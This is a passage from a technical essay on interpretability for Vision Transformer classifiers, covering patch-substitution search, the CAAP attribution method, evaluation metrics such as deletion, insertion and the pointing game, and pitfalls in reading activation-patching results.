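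Allowing each position in the recipient to receive only the token from the same position in the donor avoids this problem. There are then 196 single replacements and 19,110 pairs, and testing every pair takes about 19 seconds at the same speed. No token ends up with the wrong position information. This works best when the two photographs line up, as they do when an image generator has repainted the cat as a collie.

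### Why greedy search misses redundant pairs

A greedy search chooses each replacement by its immediate effect, so it can miss a redundant pair. Suppose the cat logit is 3 higher than the dog logit in a network with only these two classes. Replacing the ear and flank patches together reduces the gap by 4, but replacing either alone does nothing. Replacing any of ten other patches reduces the gap by 0.4, and these effects add up. The greedy search replaces eight of these ten, which reduces the gap by 3.2 and changes the class, although replacing only the ear and flank would have been enough.

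Restoring the eight patches one at a time doesn't reveal the mistake. Each restoration puts the cat logit ahead again by 0.2, so every replacement appears necessary. A set can pass this check even when a different, smaller set would also work.

Working backwards finds the pair in this example. The researcher replaces all 12 patches, which shifts the gap by 8, then keeps restoring whichever patch makes the least difference, as long as the prediction stays "dog". This restores all ten minor patches and leaves only the ear and flank replaced. For 196 positions, each with a fixed donor token, the search takes at most 19,306 runs. Replacing every patch at the input produces the donor photograph, so the search also starts from an ordinary image.

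Backward search can fail too. If another patch were worth 3.5 by itself, the search would restore that patch and keep the ear and flank replaced, even though replacing that patch alone would have changed the class. Running both searches and taking the smaller set is an improvement that takes little extra computation, but it still doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

Beam search keeps several combinations at each step instead of only the best one. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) uses it to find multiple sets of regions that are each sufficient for a classification, after an attribution map has narrowed down the candidates. Jiang and colleagues used the same method. It suits redundant evidence because it looks for sufficient regions, and the ear and the flank are each sufficient alone. A beam search for the smallest damaging change could still drop both at the first step, because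 replacing only one of them has no effect. Vandenhende and colleagues' search also adds one replacement at a time, and they leave searching for several at once to future work.

### How much a single patch can do

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022) show in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* that the effect of one patch on an image classifier depends heavily on what replaces it. They damaged randomly chosen patches with 15 kinds of natural corruption at the highest severity. With 32 of the 196 patches corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified only 1.8% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Even with 160 corrupted, it misclassified 22.1%.

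They then optimised the pixels of a patch to cause a mistake. One such adversarial patch made DeiT-small misclassify 61.5% of images, and two made it misclassify 95.4%. The rates were lower, at 30.6% and 59.3%, for ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size and accuracy trained in the same way. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. The transformer gave little weight to naturally corrupted patches, even when those patches were on the object, but adversarial patches drew attention. Spreading attention more evenly made adversarial patches less effective, which supports this explanation.

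One token can therefore change a Vision Transformer's prediction, so replacing less than 1% of the image doesn't by itself explain why a collie's muzzle has a small effect. The muzzle may offer too little evidence for "dog", or the rest of the cat may outweigh it. A search through 38,416 pairs for the largest shift may select a token because it attracts an unusual amount of attention in that photograph rather than because it shows a dog. Gu and colleagues found that their adversarial patches hardly worked on other images, so it is useful to test the selected token in several other cat photographs.

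### When the object's tokens are not enough

Two studies of vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, show that replacing all of an object's tokens may not be enough to change the answer. In the square-swapping experiments of *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, replacing only the tokens of the two outer squares in a row or column of three did not reliably reverse the model's answer, but also replacing the tokens of the surrounding strips of background did.

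The strips are much larger than the squares. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the spatial-binding study's main model, a square covers 2 × 2 tokens in a 12 × 12 grid, while a strip is four tokens wide and contains 48 tokens if it runs the full height of the grid. Replacing more tokens tends to have a larger effect, but size alone doesn't explain why the model switched to the colour of the square on the opposite side instead of just becoming less accurate. The switch is what we would expect if the strips carry information about order.

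Another experiment in the same study shows that one source of information can hide another. The researchers removed the order information that came from the image encoder by using tokens from images with a single centred square and from an empty image. The model still answered 60% of the questions about squares correctly, where guessing would give 33%. Swapping only the squares' tokens now reversed the answer in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. The researchers conclude that the language model builds its own record of the order on the object tokens, and that this record has little influence while the encoder's information is available. The original object swap alone might have suggested that these tokens never carry order information.

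The pattern also varied between models. In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which suggests that its encoder contributed little. A classifier might differ again, since it doesn't need to know which object is on the left to name one of them.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, intervened inside the image encoders of three vision-language models. These encoders are Vision Transformers, so they are closer to the classifiers discussed here. The models were given pairs of scatter plots and asked questions such as how many points a plot contains or where the red star is. At each encoder layer, the researchers copied tokens from one plot into the same positions in the other, replacing the tokens that contained data points, all the other tokens, or the whole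 layer. A swap counted as successful if the model then gave the answer for the plot the tokens came from.

At layer 0, swapping the data-point tokens succeeded every time. In deeper layers, it succeeded less often, while swapping the other tokens stayed about as effective or became more so. Swapping all the tokens in a layer worked better than swapping either group alone. Tartaglini and colleagues take this as a sign that the two groups interact.

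The evidence that information spreads is strong, but the evidence for an interaction is weaker, because two independent effects would also be larger together than either one alone. Counting successes makes an interaction harder to detect, since the answer changes only once the total shift in logits is large enough. For example, if the answer changes at a shift of 3 and each group of patches contributes 2, neither swap succeeds alone and the combined swap always does, even though the interaction in logits is zero.

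Image classifiers show related behaviour. In Huang and Chang's counting network, copying only some of the shapes often moved the count only part of the way to the donor's count. Methods that score patches by insertion also work better with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods than with single tokens.

The researcher can apply the interaction formula to whole regions of a photograph, using only three substitution runs per layer. Suppose that after block 6, replacing all the cat's tokens shifts the dog-minus-cat logit difference by 1.5, replacing all the background tokens shifts it by 0.5, and replacing both shifts it by 5. The interaction is 5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 3, so most of the effect appears only when the evidence for "cat" in both regions is replaced. Repeating the test at the input shows whether the background was already redundant with the cat in the photograph or became so as information spread between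 tokens. To check that the effect isn't due to the number of tokens replaced, the researcher can replace the same number with tokens from another photograph of a tabby on a sofa.

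## Scoring every patch by inserting it into a blank image

Inserting a patch into a blank image can reveal the evidence it contains even when other patches in the photograph contain the same evidence. Izadi and colleagues based Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP) on this idea. The method scores every patch, and the scores together form an attribution map of the photograph.

In CAAP, the donor is the photograph that the researcher wants to explain and the recipient is a plain white image. To score the ear patch in a ViT-B/16, the researcher would:

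1. Run the network on the cat photograph and store all tokens after every block.
2. Do the same for the white image, which is necessary only once for all photographs.
3. Start from the white image's stored tokens and, in blocks 1 to 8, overwrite those at the ear and its eight neighbours with the photograph's tokens.
4. Recompute the class token block by block, letting it attend to nine patch tokens from the photograph and 187 from the white image.
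5. From block 9 onwards, also recompute the nine inserted tokens.
6. Record the score for "tabby cat", then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other patches.

The last block in which CAAP overwrites tokens is two thirds of the way through the network, rounded up, which is block 16 in a "Large" model with 24 blocks. If $S_i$ is the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of patch $i$, $x$ the photograph and $x_0$ the white image, then

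$$\tilde z_j^{\ell} = \begin{cases} z_j^{\ell}(x) & \text{if } j \in S_i \text{ and } \ell \le \lceil 2L/3 \rceil \\ z_j^{\ell}(x_0) & \text{if } j \notin S_i, \text{ for every } \ell \end{cases}$$

The other 187 patch tokens keep their blank values through the last block. In an ordinary substitution, those tokens could take in information about the ear and pass it to the class token. CAAP prevents this, so its score measures only what the class token can get from the nine inserted tokens. This is a narrower test than activation patching as Izadi and colleagues generally define it, where all remaining states follow the network's normal computation. CAAP will therefore underestimate a patch that normally influences the class token through other patches.

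### Scoring all patches in one run

Scoring the patches one at a time takes 196 partial runs per photograph. Izadi and colleagues describe a faster version that gives the network 196 class tokens, one per patch. Each class token can attend to the photograph's tokens in its own neighbourhood and to the white image's tokens everywhere else, but not to the other class tokens. Each photograph then requires only one ordinary run and one run with the additional class tokens. They state that this gives exactly the same scores as the patch-by-patch algorithm.

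That is true up to the last overwritten block, because until then every class token reads stored values. After that, the patch-by-patch algorithm recomputes the nine inserted tokens among blank surroundings, while the one-run version carries only the class tokens forward. In blocks 9 to 12, its class tokens would have to read either the photograph's own late tokens, which amounts to overwriting through to the last block, or something else that the algorithm does not use. An exact version would need separate copies of the inserted tokens for each patch, because the ear's token changes depending on which neighbours are inserted with it. For a 14 × 14 grid, with neighbourhoods cut off at the border, that makes 1,600 extra tokens in the last four blocks. The code may include this step even though the description omits it.

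A further shortcut replaces the blank tokens' part of the attention step with two fixed quantities. Let $Z_0$ be the sum of the blank tokens' exponentiated attention scores in the run on the white image, and $\bar v_0$ the plain average of their value vectors. The update for a class token with query $q$ is then approximately

$$a \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in S_i} e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\, v_j + Z_0\, \bar v_0}{\sum_{j \in S_i} e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt d} + Z_0}$$

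This works if the class token attends to blank patches in much the same way whatever patch is inserted, and Izadi and colleagues report that it does. They estimate that this reduces computation about tenfold, with almost no change in the quality of the maps. But their comparison is too small to rule out a modest loss of quality. Some of its percentages, such as 77.78 and 74.07, are consistent with a test on only 27 images.

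### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Nobody knows the true importance of each patch, so researchers test attribution maps indirectly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that are now standard. For the deletion score, the researcher removes pixels from the photograph, starting with the highest-ranked in the map, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter to the prediction, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. For the insertion score, the researcher starts from a blurred photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area.

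If the tabby probability starts at 90% and falls to 40%, 10%, 5% and 0% as the researcher removes each quarter of the pixels, the deletion score is 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the probability rises from 10% in the blurred image to 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the insertion score is 70. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives a combined score of 45.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred starting image for insertion because revealing pixels on a plain canvas can create false evidence for a class. For example, an oval region on a grey background may be classified as a balloon. For deletion they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

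The pointing game instead compares the map with human annotations. The map scores a hit if its highest point is on the object, and the result is the percentage of hits. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the game, also measured the score from always pointing at the centre of the image. This was 69.5% on the VOC07 photographs but 27.7% on COCO, where scenes are more crowded. A pointing score therefore means little without this baseline, which Izadi and colleagues don't report. A classifier may also rely on the background, and a map that correctly shows this will count as a miss.

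### Results on large networks

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with nine other attribution methods on four large Vision Transformers, using a random sample of 500 validation images per dataset. The table gives CAAP's results on ImageNet beside those of the best competing method, which varies by row and measure:

| Network | Insertion minus deletion: CAAP | Best other method | Pointing game: CAAP | Best other method |
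|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 22.79 | 73.44% | 53.12% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 | 74.22% | 56.25% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 28.51 | 41.41% | 45.31% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 | 82.81% | 70.31% |

On ViT-L/16, ViT-CX came closest to CAAP on both measures. It masks patch embeddings and combines the effects. The pointing scores seem to come from fewer than 500 images, because every pointing score in the table is a multiple of 1/128 and the reported error margins also fit a sample of 128. With that sample size, CAAP's lead on ViT-L/16 would be 26 images, which is still too large to attribute to chance.

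On DeiT3-L, CAAP did worse than Libra IxG+, a gradient-based method that corrects how gradients flow through a transformer. CAAP had the lowest deletion score of all the methods (31.56), but its insertion score was only 64.84, against 69.49 for Libra IxG+. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found a similar trade-off on a convolutional network, where sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. CAAP tends to produce compact maps, which may partly explain the result.

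They also tested a ViT-B/16 on three other datasets. CAAP led clearly on photographs of pets (41.02 against 37.47) and narrowly on food (32.39 against 31.37). On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers tend to get wrong, Libra IxG+ led 20.74 to 20.33. The food and ImageNet-Hard results are effectively ties, since each score has an error margin of about one point.

Izadi and colleagues don't explain the weak pointing score on DINOv2-L. One possible cause is that some patch tokens in large models stop representing their own location. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* describes earlier findings of this, as well as isolated outliers in the attention maps. If a background token holds information about the whole image, inserting it into the white image could produce a high class score where there is no object. One such token is enough to cause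 a miss in the pointing game, because only the highest point counts. It would have less effect on a measure that uses the whole map. CAAP still had the best result on DINOv2-L (52.76 against 50.10) on one such measure, which tests how well the map separates object pixels from background pixels.

### Choosing the blank, the neighbourhood and the depth

CAAP's results hardly depended on the type of blank image. Izadi and colleagues tried white, black, the dataset's average colour, random noise and blurred noise, and each network's deletion and insertion scores were similar across all five. The pointing scores varied somewhat more.

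A blank image can still favor some classes. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) filled whole images with the usual replacement values and found that, for most of these values, the classifier still confidently predicted some class. This does little harm within one CAAP map, because every patch starts from the same blank score, but it matters when a researcher compares maps for different classes. If the white image already has a logit of 2 for "Border collie" and 0 for "tabby cat", every patch starts 2 higher in the collie map, so the researcher should subtract the blank image's logit for each class from that class's map. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) avoids replacement values by dropping tokens, which is possible because a transformer can process any number of them.

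The size of the neighbourhood made more difference. Inserting a single token gave worse results overall than inserting a cross of five tokens, a 3 × 3 square or a 5 × 5 square. Izadi and colleagues use the 3 × 3 square by default. They argue that features spread to neighbouring tokens, so one token often carries too little evidence. The gain could also have simpler explanations. Nine tokens draw more of the class token's attention than one when all the others are blank. Adjacent patches also share six of their nine inserted tokens, which smooths the map and may remove noise. Averaging single-token scores over the same squares would show how much of the gain comes from smoothing alone. Whatever the explanation, a high score applies to the whole square and not necessarily to the patch at its centre.

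To choose the depth, Izadi and colleagues overwrote tokens from the first block up to a cut-off and tried different cut-offs throughout the network. On all four networks, the deletion and insertion results were best at an intermediate cut-off. They propose that tokens in early blocks hold little class information, while tokens in late blocks have mixed in too much information from the rest of the scene.

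They support this with attention weights, averaged separately for pairs of patches on the same object, on different objects, and on an object and the background. Attention within objects rose in the early layers and exceeded attention to everything else by the most around the middle layers. Later it fell, while attention from objects to the background grew. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found a similar order in Vision Transformers that compare two objects. Attention within an object peaked first, then attention between objects, and finally attention to the background.

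A token from the middle of the network also carries information from other patches, though. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well networks recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts. Performance fell most when the researchers limited attention in the middle blocks to patches one or two steps away. Distant patches therefore seem to matter most for shape in those blocks, which CAAP's default range covers. The cat's ear token after block 8 may already reflect the outline of the whole animal.

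The attention weights make the explanation plausible but don't establish it, because they show where information could move, not which class evidence actually moved. The depth test also changes two things at once, since a later cut-off supplies tokens from deeper layers and gives the class token more blocks in which to attend to the photograph's tokens. Overwriting a fixed number of blocks at different depths would separate these effects.

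### Inserting tokens or pixels

If a patch's pixels were enough to score it, there would be no need to store internal states. Izadi and colleagues tested this by pasting the same 3 × 3 squares of pixels into the blank image and running the network normally. They report a large advantage for CAAP, but some of the printed numbers are inconsistent. On CLIP-L, pixel insertion has an insertion score of 75.33 and a deletion score of 43.86. The difference is 31.47, but the paper gives 14.93. The same thing happens on all four networks:

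| Network | Pixel insertion, as printed | Pixel insertion, recalculated | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 10.63 | 13.88 | 30.75 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 14.93 | 31.47 | 41.52 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 19.59 | 29.62 | 36.98 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 22.16 | 31.17 | 33.28 |

Each printed difference matches, to within rounding, this method's insertion score minus another method's deletion score, which is in the row below. The most likely explanation is a subtraction error. If so, CAAP still wins on every network with the corrected differences, but its lead shrinks from 26.6 points to 10.1 on CLIP-L and from 11.1 to 2.1 on DeiT3-L. Pixel insertion would also do slightly better on CLIP-L and DINOv2-L than any of the nine published methods that Izadi and colleagues compared with CAAP.

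Another error in the paper understates CAAP's result. For DeiT3-S, a smaller network, the paper lists the difference between CAAP's insertion and deletion scores as 34.75, which is below Grad-CAM's 39.83. But the two scores, 68.23 and 26.66, differ by 41.57, which would put CAAP ahead.

In the pointing game, CAAP scored 12 to 20 percentage points higher than pixel insertion on three networks, but on DINOv2-L it scored 41.41% and pixel insertion scored 52.34%. The DINOv2-L result fits the idea that some of that network's tokens hold information about the whole image. Pixel insertion computes a patch's tokens without the rest of the photograph, so the tokens of a background patch can't contain information about the object. But the gap is only 14 images if the sample was 128, so the evidence is weak.

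Izadi and colleagues conclude that pixels alone don't recreate the internal evidence that the network uses. The scores are consistent with this, but the two procedures also treat the blank patches differently. With pixel insertion, these patches can pass on information about the ear, while CAAP keeps their tokens fixed. To isolate the benefit of context, a researcher could insert the ear's pixels into the blank image, compute the ear's tokens there, and then insert those tokens as CAAP does, with the surrounding tokens held at their blank values.

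Context is useful, but it can also make the map misleading. A sofa token that has absorbed information about the cat can get a high CAAP score even though its pixels show only fabric. The map shows where class information is available to the class token in the first two thirds of the network, but that information may have come from elsewhere in the image.

### Judging a token method by altering pixels

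The deletion and insertion scores can't show whether CAAP has located the right internal states, because they only measure how the prediction responds to changed pixels. If a sofa token carried much of the evidence for "tabby cat", a map that marked it would be correct about the token but would still get a poor deletion score, because blacking out the sofa's pixels leaves the cat visible.

The scores also depend on how the researcher alters the pixels. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and found that the methods' ranking by deletion score changed with the replacement value. They saw the same instability on a Vision Transformer and proved that the problem exists for a linear model. For that model, the best map multiplies each pixel by its weight when the researcher replaces pixels with zeros, but uses the weights alone when the researcher adds uniform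 noise. Rankings by insertion score were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike real photographs.

Researchers can also optimise a map for these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly, and points out that a high score shows only that the retained pixels are sufficient along that sequence of images. CAAP is not trained on the scores, though Izadi and colleagues used them to assess its cut-off depth on the same four networks. Metric-Driven Attributions, one of the methods they compared it with, scored only 5.10 on ViT-L/16, even though it was designed to optimise insertion and deletion. The test may have used different replacement values from the ones that method was designed for, which could explain the low score, but they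 didn't investigate this.

The scores are useful for comparing maps of the same network, but not for comparing networks. Izadi and colleagues applied CAAP to four convolutional networks and write that insertion minus deletion was much smaller for these than for transformers. Their tables show the opposite, with values of 42 to 49 for the convolutional networks and 31 to 42 for the four large transformers. The convolutional networks had lower insertion scores than the transformers, but their deletion scores were lower by a larger margin. A network that loses confidence quickly when pixels are removed will get a low deletion score from almost any reasonable map.

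### A blank background or a rival object

Replacing a patch with a collie's muzzle tests whether the patch favours a tabby over a collie, but inserting the patch into a white image doesn't, so a patch can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose that inserting the cat's eye into the white image raises both the tabby and collie logits by 3, while inserting its striped flank raises the tabby logit by 2 and leaves the collie logit unchanged. A CAAP map for "tabby cat" would rank the eye above the flank, even though only the flank favours a tabby over a collie.

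The post *how to think about activation patching* describes a similar choice for language models that complete sentences in which John gives something to Mary. If the comparison sentence swaps the two names, the model still has to identify the recipient, so the comparison isolates which name it picks. If a third person, Charlie, is the giver, this step is unnecessary, and the comparison covers the whole process. A collie photograph is like the swapped names because the network still has to recognise an animal, while a white image removes that task as well.

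A researcher can adapt CAAP to compare two classes with almost no extra computation, because each class token produces logits for all 1,000 classes. Subtracting the collie logit from the tabby logit at every patch, and then subtracting the same difference for the white image, gives a map of what separates the two classes. In the example, the eye would score 0 and the flank 2. The method still scores each patch without the rest of the photograph's evidence around it, and Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP doesn't fully capture interactions between patches. Two patches that raise the score only when both are present may therefore both get low scores, unless their tokens already contain information about each other.

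CAAP can also reduce the number of runs needed to search for rival substitutions. Trying every collie token at the 20 highest-scoring positions in the cat photograph takes 3,920 runs per layer, compared with 38,416 for all positions. The researcher should also include some randomly chosen low-scoring positions, because a patch that matters only in combination with others could score low.

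## What a substitution shows about the classifier, and what it does not

Suppose a researcher replaces the token on a cat's face with a collie's muzzle token after block 6, and the dog-minus-cat logit difference rises by 2. This result supports only the claim that the later blocks respond to the difference between these two vectors at this position, in this photograph and with this donor. Concluding that the classifier used the cat's face here, or that it recognises cats in general by their faces, would require more evidence.

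### From a shift to a claim about a region

The rise of 2 doesn't show that the cat's face is necessary for "tabby cat" or that the muzzle is sufficient for "Border collie". Removing the face tests whether it is necessary, and inserting the muzzle tests whether it is sufficient. Both results depend on the rest of the image.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived how far the two directions can differ. Suppose an image generator repaints the cat as a collie, and the researcher swaps the face token both ways, with these (invented) results:

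| Run | Cat logit minus dog logit |
|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 3 |
| Cat photograph with the collie's face token | 1 |
| Collie version with the cat's face token | −4.5 |
| Collie version | −5 |

Removing the cat's face token lowers the "cat" score by 2 points, but inserting it into another image raises the score by only 0.5. The 1.5-point difference is an interaction, the part of the effect that depends on the other tokens also coming from a cat photograph. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that three factors limit the size of this interaction: how much the replaced state differs between the two inputs, how much the rest of the network's state differs, and how strongly the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero.

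They tested this on attention heads in language models by ranking the heads by their effect in each direction. When the two sentences differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On another task, where the sentences were altered more heavily, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A cat on a sofa and a collie in a park differ in almost everything, so the two directions could easily disagree for that pair of images too. Repainted images should reduce the disagreement, and reporting both directions would show how much is left.

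Even when a token matters in both directions, its influence may not come from the pixels of its own patch. Swapping the token for Huang and Chang's square changed the count, although the square looked the same in both images. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports a related result for individual features inside a Vision Transformer. The researchers inserted image patches in order of importance and measured how quickly each feature became active again. The patches ranked highest by an attribution method restored the feature much better than the patches where it had originally been most active. A feature can therefore be active at one position because of what the image shows at another.

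Swapping the pixels at a token's position tests whether the token's own patch matters, but a small effect could also mean that other patches show the same evidence. The researcher should replace those patches as well before concluding that the token's own patch doesn't matter.

To generalise to other photographs, a researcher needs to test a sample of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that results apply only to the range of inputs tested. If a face swap works in all of 20 randomly chosen cat photographs, the researcher can be 95% confident that it works in at least 86% of such photographs. This estimate applies only to the kind of photograph sampled, so 20 photographs of cats on sofas provide little evidence about cats in snow.

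### The switch from tabby cat to Border collie

A substitution can completely change a prediction without showing where in the image the evidence for it was. Joseph switched a Vision Transformer's prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by replacing the output of one attention head (head 4 in layer 11, apparently the last block) at the class token. Joseph's post does not report this result for any patch token.

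The head's output there is a weighted sum of the value vectors of all 50 tokens, 49 of them patch tokens, so replacing it replaces the contributions of every patch at once. The same vector could come from one ear token with a weight of 0.4, or from four tokens with that same value vector and weights of 0.1 each. The flip shows that the prediction depended on this head's output, but not which of these cases produced it.

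Joseph notes that the head's attention pattern gathers information from the cat's ears and face. This makes those patches good candidates, but an attention weight measures only how much of a token's value vector enters the sum. It doesn't show whether that vector pushes the prediction towards "cat", or whether the information came from the ear's own pixels. Joseph also describes a "scratchpad" token to the right of the collie, and leaves open how much cat and dog information it contains at each layer. The photograph evidently shows both animals, and Joseph also leaves open whether the head plays the same role in other such photographs.

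The researcher could locate the evidence more precisely by replacing each token's contribution to the head's sum, one at a time. If this is the last block, no other patch token can pass the change on, so these replacements cover everything that reaches the class token through this head. Swapping the pixels at the most influential positions would then test whether the evidence came from those patches.

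### Other explanations for a shift, and for no shift

When a muzzle token moves the prediction towards "dog", the researcher should consider at least these explanations before concluding that the original patch showed important cat evidence:

| Possible cause of the shift | Test |
|---|---|
| The swap removed cat evidence but added none for "dog" | Compare the separate logits, and use a teapot or an empty sofa as the donor |
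| The muzzle token carried information from the rest of the collie photograph | Compute the muzzle token in an otherwise blank image |
| The original token carried information from elsewhere in the cat photograph | Swap the pixels at the same position |
| The muzzle token kept its old position | Use a muzzle from the target position |
| The muzzle token attracted an unusual amount of attention | Compare its attention weights with those of other donors |
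| The researcher picked the largest of many effects | Repeat the swap with new donors |

A result near zero is at least as hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on making interpretability methods accessible to non-experts, gives the common reading that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That is one possibility, but there are others:

| Possible reason for no shift | Test |
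|---|---|
| Other patches contain the same evidence | Replace them together |
| Attention restored the old content | Hold the token at the donor's values |
| The class token had already collected the evidence | Swap in an earlier layer |
| The donor token contained little evidence for "dog" | Insert it into a blank image and check the dog logit |
| The swap raised both logits equally | Compare the separate logits |
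| Later parts of the network compensated | Let the change reach one later component at a time |

If the ear and flank are redundant, the information in the replaced token is also present elsewhere. If later components compensate, the network normally uses the replaced token but can work without it. In language models, researchers have found attention heads that do little until another head fails, then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. A component that contributes 3 logits would then appear to contribute only 0.9. Image classifiers may compensate more or less than the language models behind this estimate.

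In path patching, the last test in the table, the researcher lets the new token affect only one later attention head and keeps all other components at their original values. If one head lowers the cat logit by 3 and another raises it by 2, the total effect is a drop of only 1, which is smaller than the effect of either head.

### A study that found effects outside the object

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested whether influential tokens lie on the object that a model should rely on. They first used CLIP, which encodes images and text separately and scores how well a picture matches a description. Each photograph came with a description of one object, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and a box around that object. They added random noise to the photograph, then restored one token at one layer from the clean run. A token's effect is the share of the lost similarity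 score that restoring it recovers, as in the normalised effect for two classes.

Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the box was 0.062. It rose slightly in later layers but stayed weak. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important without being on the object the description names.

Their measure of overlap makes this result hard to interpret. For a patch $P$ and a box $B$, it is the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

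$$\mathrm{IoU}(P, B) = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

If the box is as large as 20 patches, a patch completely inside it scores 1/20, or 0.05, and no patch can score higher. Kumar S and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a token that has an effect of 0.718 but an overlap of only 0.049. A patch completely inside a box the size of 20.4 patches would get this score, as would a patch half inside a box the size of about 9.7 patches. A patch outside the box would score zero, so the token is at least partly inside the box and may be entirely on the lady. Several other highly ranked tokens had zero overlap, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

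The correlation can also be low when every influential token is on the object. Suppose an image has 196 patches, 40 of them in the object's box, and only the four tokens on the lady's face have any effect. The correlation between effect and overlap is 0.29, because the other 36 patches in the box have the same overlap but no effect. If those four tokens matter in only 3 of 12 layers and the researcher pools all layers, it falls to 0.14. Pooling photographs with boxes of different sizes can reduce it further, because patches in small boxes get higher overlap scores. The observed 0.062 is still lower than the correlations in these examples, and the correlations for individual layers were weak too. But it is much closer to what perfect localisation could produce than it first appears.

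Kumar S and colleagues then tested six larger models that answer questions about images, on photographs corrupted with blur or a diffusion model's noise. The correlations ranged from −0.022 to 0.091. They ran four of the models ten times for each type of corruption, one six times and one only once.

They also report how many of the most influential tokens were among those that overlapped the box most. The paper doesn't state the length of these lists, but the numbers fit lists of ten. The two lists for LLaVA-1.5 shared 2.0 tokens on average under diffusion noise. If the ranking covers the 576 patch tokens of that model's image encoder, two random lists of ten would share only 0.17 on average. All patches fully inside the box tie for the highest overlap, so the overlap list contains an arbitrary ten of them. If the box contained 50 patches and all ten influential tokens were inside it, the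 lists would share two tokens on average, so the LLaVA-1.5 result is compatible with strong localisation. The lists for InternVL shared only 0.08 tokens, so the models may differ. One printed value for the similarity of two lists is negative, which is impossible, so these columns warrant some caution.

A patch outside the object's bounding box can also have a real effect on the prediction. *CIGMA*, a method for explaining what individual attention heads contribute, starts from the observation that Vision Transformers often rely on background correlations instead of the object.

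### Why the CLIP results disagree with CAAP

Izadi and colleagues obtained a very different result with CAAP, whose highest-scoring point fell on the object in 74% of photographs for a large CLIP model. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Kumar S and colleagues | Izadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The same photograph with noise or blur | A white image |
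| Tokens inserted | One | Up to nine neighbours |
| Layers | One at a time | First two thirds together |
| Other patch tokens | Can respond to the inserted token | Keep their blank values |
| Output | Match with a description of one object | Score for the image's class |
| Object location | Box | Pixel mask |
| Main measures | Correlation with overlap | Highest point, and separation of object from background |

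Any of these differences could contribute. In a noisy photograph, for example, a restored background token can combine with faint traces of the object, and may raise the similarity score just by making the picture look less noisy. The blank tokens in CAAP don't allow either effect.

A researcher could find the cause of the disagreement by running both methods on the same CLIP model and photographs, then scoring each method's maps with the other's measure. If CAAP's maps also have a correlation of about 0.06 with overlap, most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If the correlation is much higher, the researcher can change one part of the design at a time, starting with the noisy recipient.

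A better common measure would compare the share of the total positive effect inside the object's mask with the share of the image that the mask covers. If the mask covers 20% of the image but contains 60% of the effect, it contains three times as much as it would if the effect were spread evenly. This measure doesn't penalise large objects or require every object patch to matter.

For influential tokens outside the mask, a pixel swap at the input would help show whether the background itself provides evidence.

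### Patch tokens with unusually long vectors

Some background tokens may strongly affect the prediction because they hold information about the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes earlier research on patch tokens whose vectors are much longer than those of other tokens, usually called high-norm tokens. They occur mainly in plain background areas and receive a lot of attention from the class token. Probes did poorly at recovering their position or the pixels of their patch, but a classifier given only one of these tokens identified the image's class better than one given an ordinary patch token.

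If a sofa token has become a high-norm token, replacing it could remove information about the whole cat. A high-norm donor token from the grass in a collie photograph could add evidence for "dog" even though its patch shows no part of the dog. About 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2 have high norms, or roughly four in an image with 196 patches. These tokens are easy to overlook because there are so few, but they can produce the strongest points in a map.

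*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) provides evidence that the position of high-norm tokens can be changed independently of the image content. The researchers found a small set of neurons that create these tokens' long vectors, and intervened on the neurons to move the tokens. Moving them onto misleading text in an image masked the local information there and improved the model's robustness to such text by 43%. A strong effect from substituting a high-norm token is therefore weak evidence that the pixels at that position matter.

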